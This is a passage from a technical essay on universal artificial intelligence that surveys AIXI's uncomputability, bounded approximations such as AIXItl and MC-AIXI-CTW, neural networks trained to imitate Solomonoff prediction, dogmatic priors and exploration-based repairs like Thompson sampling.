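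Leike and Hutter then asked how uncomputable these objects are. Mathematicians rank such objects in levels. Just above the computable objects are those, such as M, that a program can approximate from one side. Next are the limit-computable objects, for which a program can produce an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Objects above that level can't be computed even in this way unless the program can consult an oracle that answers questions about halting. Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise it couldn't guide practical research.

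| object | where Leike and Hutter place it |
|---|---|
| the prior M(x) | approachable from below, not computable |
| predictions from M | limit-computable, not approachable from one side |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | not computable; at most one level above limit-computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, as first defined | at most two levels above; not limit-computable for some universal machines |
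| near-optimal AIXI, finite lifetime | limit-computable |
| near-optimal AIXI, infinite horizon, as first defined | at most one level above; not limit-computable for some universal machines |
| near-optimal AIXI, infinite horizon, revised definition | limit-computable |

Ties between actions are one reason why AIXI can rank at a higher level of incomputability than its predictions. In the example with two cycles remaining, both plans were worth exactly 2. A program that can only estimate the two values may alternate forever between which it ranks first, and so never settle on an action. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best can ignore ties, which lowers the level by one.

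The infinite horizon caused the other difficulty. Hutter's original definition counted only rewards in histories that go on forever. Given a choice between a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world and a reward of 0.01 followed by no further reward forever, the agent chose the 0.01. Leike and Hutter changed the definition so that every reward counts, which made near-optimal AIXI limit-computable. For some universal machines, near-optimal AIXI is still not computable.

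AIXI is computable only in a technical sense, when it has a fixed lifetime, such as 100 cycles, and a finite number of possible actions and observations. Its behaviour is then a finite table, and some program contains that table. But no general procedure can find the right table for every lifetime.

### A costly scheme and an uncomputable one

Shannon's standard is demanding, but two people can meet it with pencils and a sheet of random digits by running the one-time pad by hand, and they can send more by exchanging more key. In contrast, a computer with more speed and memory can run more programs for longer, but no amount of either will let it certify AIXI's next action.

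The two ideals also differ in who has unlimited computing power: the enemy in Shannon's, the agent in AIXI. Shannon's sender and receiver only had to add bits. When Goldwasser and Micali limited the enemy, they relaxed a demand that people could already satisfy, so that satisfying it would take fewer resources. An enemy can try all 2^256 seeds of a pseudorandom generator in finite time, but AIXI's search through programs never ends, because some programs never stop and no procedure can identify all of them.

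In the abstract of a 2009 paper, included in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". He may well be right that approximations predict well. But as Li and Teng showed, a good approximation does not inherit the theorem's guarantee for every source, and that guarantee was the reason for calling the method an ideal. A bounded successor to AIXI would have to make the ideal computable before making it efficient enough to use, whereas semantic security started from an ideal that was already computable.

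## Attempts to fit the ideal into a real computer, 1973 to 2026

Perfect secrecy requires a cipher to withstand every possible attacker, whereas AIXI is defined as the best of all possible agents. Limiting computing power therefore makes the requirement on ciphers easier to meet, but lowers how well the best agent can perform.

Cryptographers made secrecy easier to achieve by assuming that the enemy has limited computing power. But a limit on the agent's own computing time excludes AIXI, the agent that the definition describes, and nobody knows which of the remaining agents is best.

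The best limited agent works differently from an unlimited agent stopped early. If a chess program set out to search every possible game, after one second it would have searched only a tiny fraction of them, which would give almost no indication of which move is best. A program that plays well at one second per move relies on rules of thumb that the full search does not use, such as how much a rook is worth.

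### Running every program at once

The oldest general method for working under a time limit is 27 years older than AIXI. According to the blog post *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), the mathematician Leonid Levin published it in the Soviet Union in 1973 as a theorem without a proof. Shannon's work had some part in it. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) that many of Shannon's constructions required a search through all configurations, and that Soviet mathematicians of the 1950s badly wanted to know whether such searches could be avoided.

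Levin's method applies to problems whose answers are easy to check but may be hard to find. Factoring is an example, since multiplying the proposed factors checks the answer. The method runs all programs in parallel, gives each l-bit program a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, and checks every answer they produce. If some l-bit program would find and check the answer in t steps on its own, the search takes at most about 2^l · t steps. The factor 2^l does not depend on the size of the number being factored. *Universal Search* (2003), another blog post, therefore gives a factoring algorithm within a constant factor of the fastest possible one, although nobody knows what the fastest one is.

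The constant factor is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. If the best program is 100 bits long and takes one second to run, the guaranteed time bound is 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years.

Levin's search also leads to a version of Kolmogorov complexity that a computer can calculate. The complexity Kt of an answer is the smallest value of

ℓ(p) + log₂ T

over programs p that produce the answer, where T is the number of steps that p takes, including the check. A 100-bit program that needs a billion steps (about 2^30) gives a value of 130. A 110-bit program that needs only a thousand steps (about 2^10) gives 120, so the search reaches it first. In general, the search takes about 2^k steps to go through all answers with a complexity of up to k, and every wasted bit in a program doubles the time.

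Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's theorem, so brains must have some fairly universal and efficient way of guessing. He acknowledges that this is a hunch, and wants someone to settle whether every algorithm for the hardest problems of this kind can be beaten by a factor of ten on infinitely many inputs. One way to lower the constant is to replace the shares 2^(−l) with others that favour programs similar to those that worked before. If a 100-bit program has a share of 2^(−20), the search takes about a million times as long as the program, instead of 2^100 times. The *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, extends universal search in this way to a sequence of tasks. Earlier attempts had adjusted the shares by rules of thumb that were prone to overfitting.

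Breaking a cipher by inverting a one-way function is a search problem of this kind, so Levin's method is also the best possible attack, up to a constant. But the method requires a way to check answers. An agent cannot check that an action has the highest expected reward, even after taking it, because it sees only what that action led to. Hutter therefore needed a substitute for the check when he adapted AIXI to run in limited time.

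### A vote among programs that prove their claims

Hutter wanted a computable agent that does at least as well as any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle. He rejected the obvious approach, which is to plan using only environments that a program of that size can simulate in that time, because its guarantee is too weak. In chess, the resulting agent would outplay any program that searches all lines of play by brute force in time t, but such programs play very badly when t is reasonable.

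Hutter had whole agent programs compete, whatever methods they used. In each cycle, every program proposes an action and estimates its future reward. The agent then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

A program that always reported the maximum reward would win every vote. Hutter therefore admits only programs that come with a proof that the reward they report never exceeds their true expected reward. That expected reward is an average over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. Like the prior, it can be approximated only from below, so a program that stops after a fixed number of steps and reports the total so far cannot overestimate it.

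The agent, which Hutter called AIXItl, works as follows.

1. Before its first cycle, it writes out every string of a fixed length l_P and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each. A program that has not finished by then counts as claiming zero.
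4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim, receives the next observation and reward, and returns to step 3.

Suppose program A proposes "left" with a proof that this is worth at least 0.6. Program B proposes "right", which is worth 0.9, but its proof guarantees only 0.3. Program C assigns its action a value of 100 without a proof, so it is excluded. AIXItl goes left because that action has the highest proven value.

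Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program of at most l bits and t steps per cycle for which a proof of length at most l_P shows that it never overrates itself. After any history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as any such program's. The theorem ranks agents by the claims they can justify rather than by their results, so it holds in the example even though B's action was better. Hutter acknowledged that some programs may act well but take too long to justify their actions, and that others may never overrate themselves but have no short proof of this. He also noted that the winning program may change from one cycle to the next, and a program may do badly when it has to continue another's strategy, like a chess player who takes over mid-game.

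The running time per cycle is of the order of t · 2^l. For l = 1,000 bits, the length of only 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. The preparation takes even longer, of the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, because proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) replaced Levin's factor with a small constant by searching through proofs as well as programs, but this added a fixed running time that is larger still.

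AIXItl has the first item on the list drawn from cryptography, an exactly stated bound. But the bound applies to its competitors, and AIXItl itself needs t · 2^l steps to match programs that need t. Hutter thought there might be no agent that stays within t steps and still matches every other program that does so.

Hutter's remarks on RSA show how much AIXI leaves out by ignoring computing time. AIXI needs very little information to decrypt RSA messages, because a short program can find the secret primes by trying every possible factor, and AIXI's computing time is unlimited. AIXItl could in theory find the primes during its preparation, but no practical amount of preparation would be enough. Hutter considered this separation of learning from computing one of his key insights, and wrote that he had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", although such questions turned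 out to be most of cryptography.

### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already proposed a definition in which the winner has to respect the limit. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they fix a machine, a class of environments and a way of scoring results. A program p is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on that machine has a higher expected score:

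p = arg max V(p, machine, environments), over all programs that the machine can run.

AIXI's formula selects actions as if calculating them took no time. This formula selects programs, and it accounts for changes in the world while a program runs.

Suppose a machine that sorts parcels can carry out 50 steps before each parcel passes. Program A takes 10 steps and sorts 70% of parcels correctly. Program B would sort 90% correctly, but it takes 100 steps and so misses them all. If these are the only two programs, A is bounded optimal. On a machine twice as fast, B would finish in time and be bounded optimal instead.

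This dependence on the machine's exact speed is awkward for a theory, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker, asymptotic version. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. In the example, B meets the standard with a factor of two. Levin's search tolerates constant factors in the same way and has the same weakness, since the definition doesn't limit how large the constant can be.

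Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable and that people can construct programs that provably have it. They supported the second claim with a class of simple agent designs for which they could efficiently find the best configuration. They also claimed that bounded optimality could define the whole field of AI, but they were less sure of this claim, which they said "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

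For most machines, the definition sets a goal but gives no method for reaching it. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, and comparing them would mean running each in every kind of environment. The definition also doesn't count the computation this search would take. Goldwasser and Micali, by contrast, supplied a scheme that met their definition under a stated assumption and was efficient enough to run.

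The definition also requires the designer to choose the class of environments, a choice the universal prior was meant to make unnecessary. This may be unavoidable, because a program can be good at sorting parcels without being good at anything else.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) discusses AIXI alongside bounded optimality and counts more of the work an agent must do, including reading observations, updating beliefs and deciding what to compute. It measures a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest hint that would let an agent reach the required performance within a given amount of work. For example, an agent asked to factor a number needs no hint given enough time, but with very little time it may need to be told one of the factors.

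### An agent that learned small games

AIXI has to learn how its environment works and plan what to do there. Only the learning makes it uncomputable. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that already knows its environment can compute near-optimal actions, as long as the environment is certain to go on forever. But planning is slow. With four possible actions and 16 possible responses in each cycle, an agent looking ten cycles ahead has to consider 64^10 futures, or about 10^18.

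Veness, Ng and colleagues (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009) replaced both parts of AIXI with methods a computer could run. They regarded AIXI as a standard of optimality rather than an algorithm, and described their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, as the first computationally feasible approximation to it.

To learn, the agent uses a set of small decision trees in place of the set of all programs. Each tree predicts the next bit from the last few. For example, a tree might use a single estimate whenever the last bit was 1, but use the bit before it as well whenever the last bit was 0. Each branch ends with a count of how often a 0 or a 1 came next. There are 5 trees that use at most the last two bits, 26 that use at most three and 458,330 that use at most five. The agent combines the predictions of all the trees and gives more weight to smaller ones, much as the universal prior gives more weight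 to shorter programs.

Context tree weighting makes this practical. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, describes how each node takes an equal-weight average of the probability its own counts give to the data so far and the product of the probabilities from its two branches. The value at the top of the tree is then exactly the weighted sum over all the trees, so the agent never has to list them one by one. The work for each new bit grows with the depth of the largest tree.

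To plan, the agent samples possible futures from its model and explores the promising ones further. Given enough time, its estimates of each action's value converge to the true values under the model.

Veness and colleagues tried the agent on small problems such as tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. They did not give it the rules in advance, and they called the results encouraging.

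They also proved a limit on their learning method's prediction error. If one of the trees describes the environment exactly, and its description takes 20 bits, the total squared error is at most 20 · ln 2, or about 14, however long the agent runs. This is Solomonoff's bound with trees in place of programs, counting the errors for 0 and for 1 separately.

When no tree fits, the bound can become useless. Consider a sequence in which each 1 follows a run of zeros, and each run is one zero longer than the last. A very short program can print it. But once the runs are longer than the agent can look back, it sees only zeros both in the middle of a run and at the end, so it cannot tell when the next 1 is due. It makes a large error at the end of every run, and the total error grows without limit. MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the full guarantee for a small class of environments but gives no useful guarantee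 for many simple ones outside it.

### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. If a network is trained to predict sequences from many randomly chosen sources, and the training succeeds completely, it will make the same predictions as someone who knows how likely each source is and updates correctly on the data. To get Solomonoff's predictor, one would train the network on the output of random programs.

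Some programs never stop and some outputs never end, so *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Solomonoff's universal prior with three limits. It counts only programs of at most L bits, runs each for at most s steps and cuts off its output after n symbols. As the limits rise, this version approaches Solomonoff's original.

Grau-Moya and colleagues used programs in a language with seven instructions, an alphabet of 17 symbols and 200 memory cells. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. They trained five types of network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences per network. The types included Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

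They also trained networks on sequences generated by random context trees, for which the ideal predictor is computable. On sequences of the training length, the largest Transformer matched the ideal predictor, and the largest LSTM matched or nearly matched it. On sequences four times as long, the Transformers failed, and the LSTMs did best.

Nobody can compute the ideal's loss on sequences from the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it from the program that generated each sequence, after removing instructions that did nothing. All the networks beat this limit, but the researchers acknowledged that it is loose, so a network could beat it and still be far from the ideal. The networks also did worse on sequences from longer programs.

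Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that such data is useful for training, but could not guarantee that their networks had acquired anything like Solomonoff's universality.

### How much of the guarantee survives

In October 2026, Li and Teng supplied part of the missing theory. They had already shown that a network close to the ideal on average can still do very badly on a particular rare source, and they now found a way to limit the error on a chosen family of sources. If a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from that family, the network's extra error on it is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, where η is again the network's extra log-loss in bits. The bound does not depend on how rare the family originally was. With λ at 1% and η at 0.1 bits, the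 total extra squared error, averaged over the family, is at most about 23.

This advice is practical and fits how developers already use extra training data for important tasks. However, it requires developers to know in advance which tasks matter, and Solomonoff's predictor was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

Li and Teng also considered networks trained on a limited number of sequences. Such a network may give zero probability to a possible event that never occurred in training, which makes its expected log-loss infinite. Squared error does not have this problem, and the part due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. These results assume that the network predicts on sequences no longer than those it trained on. How well the guarantees extend to longer sequences, where the Transformers failed, is an open problem.

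All these theorems are about prediction, and an agent that acts on its predictions can turn a small average error into a large loss. For example, an agent might choose among 1,000 actions, each worth a reward of 1. If its predictor is right about 999 of them but predicts a reward of 5 for the last, the average error is 0.004, yet an agent that picks the highest predicted reward will choose the one action the predictor is wrong about. More generally, searching for high predicted rewards tends to find overestimates. An agent that keeps learning will correct the mistake after one attempt, but that helps little if the attempt does lasting damage.

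AIXItl rules out this kind of mistake by requiring a proof that each program in its vote never overestimates its future reward, but this takes an infeasible amount of computation. MC-AIXI-CTW and the trained networks have no comparable safeguard. A theorem for agents comparable to Li and Teng's theorem for predictors would have to limit how much reward an agent loses when it plans with a slightly wrong model. That limit would also have to hold in situations that are rare in training but that the agent brings about itself.

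### AIXI and the leading systems of 2026

Recent theoretical work has tried to simplify AIXI by relying more on prediction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each action instead of modeling its environment. The prediction covers a fixed number of coming cycles and is rounded down to one of a fixed set of levels. This avoids the search through possible futures, and Self-AIXI makes a similar simplification by predicting its own future actions. But AIQI still needs a universal predictor, which is the uncomputable part of AIXI.

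*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. Its 14 authors include Hutter and Legg. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. They take this to suggest that intelligence, on Legg and Hutter's measure, has no natural limit at the human level and, given the right algorithms, rises continuously with computing power and data. But they call the approximation algorithms impractical, and say that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains.

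The guarantee of eventual improvement is also weak, because it doesn't specify how well an agent will perform with a given amount of computing power. An algorithm such as AIXItl can improve forever and still be useless at any size anyone could build. Semantic security is more specific, since it requires an attacker's advantage to shrink at a set rate as keys get longer.

Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large language model to predict text from the internet approximates a universal predictor with limited resources, and that adding search and planning would move the system closer to AIXI. They take this as some support for the idea that current methods could achieve a great deal, but call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and note that today's models still struggle with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

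Their comparison helps explain why training on broad data works so well. It is weaker evidence of AIXI's practical influence, because any model trained this way approximates a mixture of whatever produced its training data, whether or not its developers know Solomonoff's work. Genewein and colleagues themselves write that modern AI is arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", and they compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a design for a modern engine. But engineers can measure how far an engine's efficiency falls short of the thermodynamic limit, whereas nobody can compute how far an AI system falls short of AIXI.

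## Whether AIXI sets an objective standard, 2010 to 2026

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the expectation averages over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and note that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. They add that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice", because it has a mathematical motivation. That is fair for the prior's general form, but its weights depend on program length, which varies with the universal machine that runs the program, and the theory does not specify a machine.

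Hutter expected AIXI to meet a second standard, defined without reference to the prior. He conjectured that in every computable environment AIXI would eventually act, on average, as well as an agent that had known the environment from the start. If that were true, the choice of machine would affect only how long AIXI took to learn.

### Agents that stop exploring

Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). The key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. It experiments only when it expects the information to bring in more reward than the experiment loses, and after enough uneventful cycles the expected gain may fall below that loss. If the environment rewards something AIXI no longer tries, AIXI never finds out. Orseau extended the result to infinite horizons and to every fixed prior, so choosing a different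 universal Turing machine doesn't avoid the problem.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, then asked what any agent could achieve in the long run. The value of a policy is its discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1. Let V*ₜ be the best value that anyone could get in the true environment from cycle t on, and Vₜ the value that the agent's own policy gets. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

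V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t grows.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V*ₜ − Vₜ over the first n cycles goes to zero as n grows. Such an agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of its time they take up shrinks to zero. Lattimore and Hutter proved four results for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

- If the discount function is computable, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.
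- No computable deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
- If a reward in cycle k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not a program can compute its actions.
- If rewards lose a fixed percentage of their value per cycle, an uncomputable agent exists that is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1.

The proof of the first result uses two environments. Suppose rewards lose 5% of their value per cycle. In the first environment, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. Going down six times in a row cuts the agent's value at the start of the run from 0.5 to at most 0.37, so an agent whose shortfall shrinks to zero must eventually stop making such runs permanently. The second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the sixth "down" in a row and every later "down" give a reward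 of 1. Always going down now has a value of 0.77. But the agent never goes down six times in a row after that point, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and never gets more than 0.5.

This argument works only against a deterministic agent, because the designer of the second environment has to know when the agent stops exploring. Eight years later, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and colleagues, 2019) described Inq, an agent that explores at random and is strongly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon is bounded.

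The third result concerns a horizon that Hutter had considered. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent of age t places half of its remaining weight on the next t cycles, so it looks about as far ahead as it has lived. To rule out hidden rewards that matter on that scale, it has to explore for stretches as long as its life so far, which takes too much of its time. With a fixed percentage discount, much less exploration is enough. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts on the first listed environment that fits its history, and in cycle n it has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. It spends only about 100 of its first million cycles exploring.

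### A prior that enforces a habit

Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI falls short in some environments whatever its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI can do almost arbitrarily badly with some priors.

Take any computable policy and call it the habit. Imagine a punishing world that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Suppose that the agent gives this world a weight of 95% and the ordinary mixture 5%, and that both put the value of the habit at 0.1. A departure is worth nothing in the punishing world and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

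0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

The agent therefore keeps to its habit. Whatever it then observes is equally likely under both hypotheses, so updating leaves the weights at 95% and 5% even after a million cycles. The agent could abandon the habit only if the habit's expected value fell to about 0.05.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that for every computable policy π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one after any history that follows π, as long as ξ still gives π a value above ε there. In the example, ε = 1/19. The new mixture is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

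Such an agent can do worse than chance. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and its habit gets only every third bit right. It will keep earning a third of the possible reward, although random guessing would earn half. Its forecasts of its own reward still converge to the truth, and it is wrong only about the actions it never takes.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles, Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" under which all policies are equally good. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, their machine reads m random bits before it runs a program, and adds one of them to each of the agent's actions. The environment therefore receives the actions encrypted with a random key, in effect Shannon's one-time pad, and the agent's expected rewards do not depend on its actions. The construction is contrived, since every program on this machine is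 longer than m bits, and it fails if the lifetime increases but the machine stays the same.

### What happened to the older optimality results

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. For a rival to do better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. A simple program can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

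The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence fares little better. Leike and Hutter proved three results about it, each for any margin ε above zero.

- Fix the machine that defines the score. Some other universal prior gives an AIXI that scores within ε of the lowest score any policy can get.
- Fix AIXI instead. Some universal prior defines a score on which this AIXI gets at most ε, while other policies get at least 1 − ε.
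- Take any computable policy. On some universal prior, its score is within ε of the maximum.

One environment is enough to prove the second result. In it, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has a weight of 99.9%, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the machine, though they allowed that it may still serve as a gold standard. Their theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would be one. Nobody has a criterion for telling bad machines from good ones.

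### Constants that wash out

One reply is that the choice of machine hardly matters in algorithmic information theory. For any two universal machines U and V there are positive constants c and C such that

c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x) for every string x.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) relies on this, and counts as predictions of its theory only those that hold for every universal machine.

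The reply is right about prediction. A mixture like the one in the example, which keeps 5% of its weight on the ordinary mixture, gives any sequence at least a twentieth of the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it. Its total log-loss can therefore be at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, higher. Yet the same 4.3 bits can cost an agent nearly all the reward it might have had. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. (AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because later punishment then carries no weight.)

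Leike and Hutter's results imply that, for a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal mixture. AIXI would therefore recommend no policy if we accepted only recommendations that hold for every universal machine.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, strengthened the case for the universal prior as a predictor. They connected it with the "learning coefficient" λ, a measure of simplicity from the statistics of models such as neural networks. In ordinary models, λ is half the number of parameters. They proved that if n data points Xⁿ come independently from a suitable source, then for any computable statistical model that meets certain conditions,

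−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ n · Lₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where Lₙ is the average loss of the model's best parameters and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in ordinary models. With ten parameters and a million data points, λ log n is about 69 in natural units, or 100 bits. The choice of machine affects only the bounded term. So two notions of simplicity with different origins turn out to be related, somewhat as the definitions of secrecy were, though the result is only an upper bound. It does not help against a dogmatic prior, whose whole effect on prediction fits inside the bounded term.

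### The search for a natural machine

Another reply is that the bad machines are unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are. But excluding them requires a definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to supply one. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move being more likely when a short program could translate between the two. The natural machines would be those where the walk spends most of its time, but Müller found that the walk has no stable long-run distribution.

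A simpler test would require a machine to have short translators to and from an agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that someone would still have to choose the reference machine. Some dogmatic machines would also pass. They estimate that running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine in the example takes about five extra bits. In the other direction, the extra length depends mainly on how complicated the habit is, and "always do nothing" is very simple, so that translator would be short too.

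Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the arbitrary choice of machine, because it requires an arbitrary choice of weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, put a prior on the universal machines and proved that the result is again an ordinary universal prior for some machine. Every universal prior can also arise in this way, so averaging excludes none of them.

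Young's predictor can learn these weights from a set of separate sequences, much as developers train a language model on documents. If the true source starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), the total excess log-loss is less than 1,000 bits however large the dataset. For a million documents, that is under a thousandth of a bit per document, so a poor starting choice is tolerable in prediction. But the data an agent gathers while following a habit fit the dogmatic and ordinary hypotheses equally well, so more of that data would not correct a poor starting choice.

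In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant settled for a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors. Another suggested that there may be no correct prior, only "the right prior for me". That position may be workable for someone building an agent, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim that AIXI's optimality is independent of the designer.

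### Exploration as a repair

The bias persists because the agent doesn't explore, so the obvious fix is to make it explore. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues did this in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), using Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for about as long as it plans ahead, and then picks again.

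In the habit example, suppose every world in the remaining 5% recommends departing from the habit. The agent then departs with probability 5% at each draw, and the chance that it still conforms after 100 draws is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If nothing terrible happens after a departure, the punishing world is permanently ruled out. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that, more generally, drawing a world close to the truth leads to good actions, and their results count against worlds that predicted less reward.

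Leike and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall, E[V*ₜ − Vₜ], goes to zero in every environment of a countable class if the agent gives each environment some initial weight. This holds whatever those weights are, so it is an objective guarantee of the kind AIXI lacks. They also proved that the average reward lost per cycle goes to zero if the discounting is well behaved and the agent can recover from its mistakes, but neither theorem gives a rate of convergence.

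Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward in the short run. Leike and colleagues consider a row of levers, where the first gives a reward slightly below 1 and exactly one of the others gives 1. With 101 levers and a reward of 0.99 for the first, an agent that always pulls the first lever loses one unit of reward in 100 cycles. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

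The guarantee also assumes that mistakes can be undone, or treats irreversible ones as harmless. If the punishing world is the real one, the sampling agent will eventually depart from the habit and receive no reward from then on. It then counts as optimal because no action is better than any other. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure.

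*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and colleagues, 2020) proves that, assuming the agent does not end up with maximal reward forever, even a weakly asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable policy from any regularly recurring situation, for any given number of cycles, infinitely often. Otherwise it would miss environments in which doing so unlocks maximal reward. Catt's thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the paper, summarizes the conclusion by saying that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated.

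Catt describes an alternative agent called Mentee, which explores only by following a human mentor and asks for help less often as it learns. In a small grid world with traps, it did better than the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a participant defending the paper said that "exploration isn't safe", so a person or some other trusted party should do it for the agent.

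### The textbook's position

Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt published the field's textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. Catt's thesis includes an adapted draft of the first chapter, in which he calls optimality under a prior "arguably a sensible choice" among several criteria, each with advantages and drawbacks. He compares AIXI to exhaustive search in chess, which nobody can carry out but which led to practical programs.

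This is a reasonable defence of AIXI as a guide to research. But the draft also states that AIXI will eventually act as well as the optimal agent in every environment it considers, which contradicts Orseau's theorem if taken literally. Hutter had proved only that if a single policy becomes optimal in every environment of a class, whatever happened beforehand, then the Bayesian agent for that class does too. Such a policy exists for some restricted classes, but not for the class of all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports the failure more plainly and recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling.

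### Death or ignorance

Some programs in the universal prior stop printing, so the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than one. AIXI's definition also leaves open how to interpret the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two interpretations, the chance that the agent dies and ignorance about what comes next. Under the second interpretation, they have the agent assume the worst continuation that its hypotheses allow.

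The readings can lead to opposite decisions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 in each cycle. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a probability of one half that the interaction ends before the agent receives the reward. Rewards lose half their value per cycle, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the ending means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the ending means ignorance, the agent assumes the environment's lowest possible reward, 1 per cycle, from then on. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes it.

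Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death, and they acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Their framework lets a designer replace the reward with any continuous utility function, which could be useful for alignment. However, they note that objective guarantees are hard to prove in such a general setting.

### Definitions that come apart

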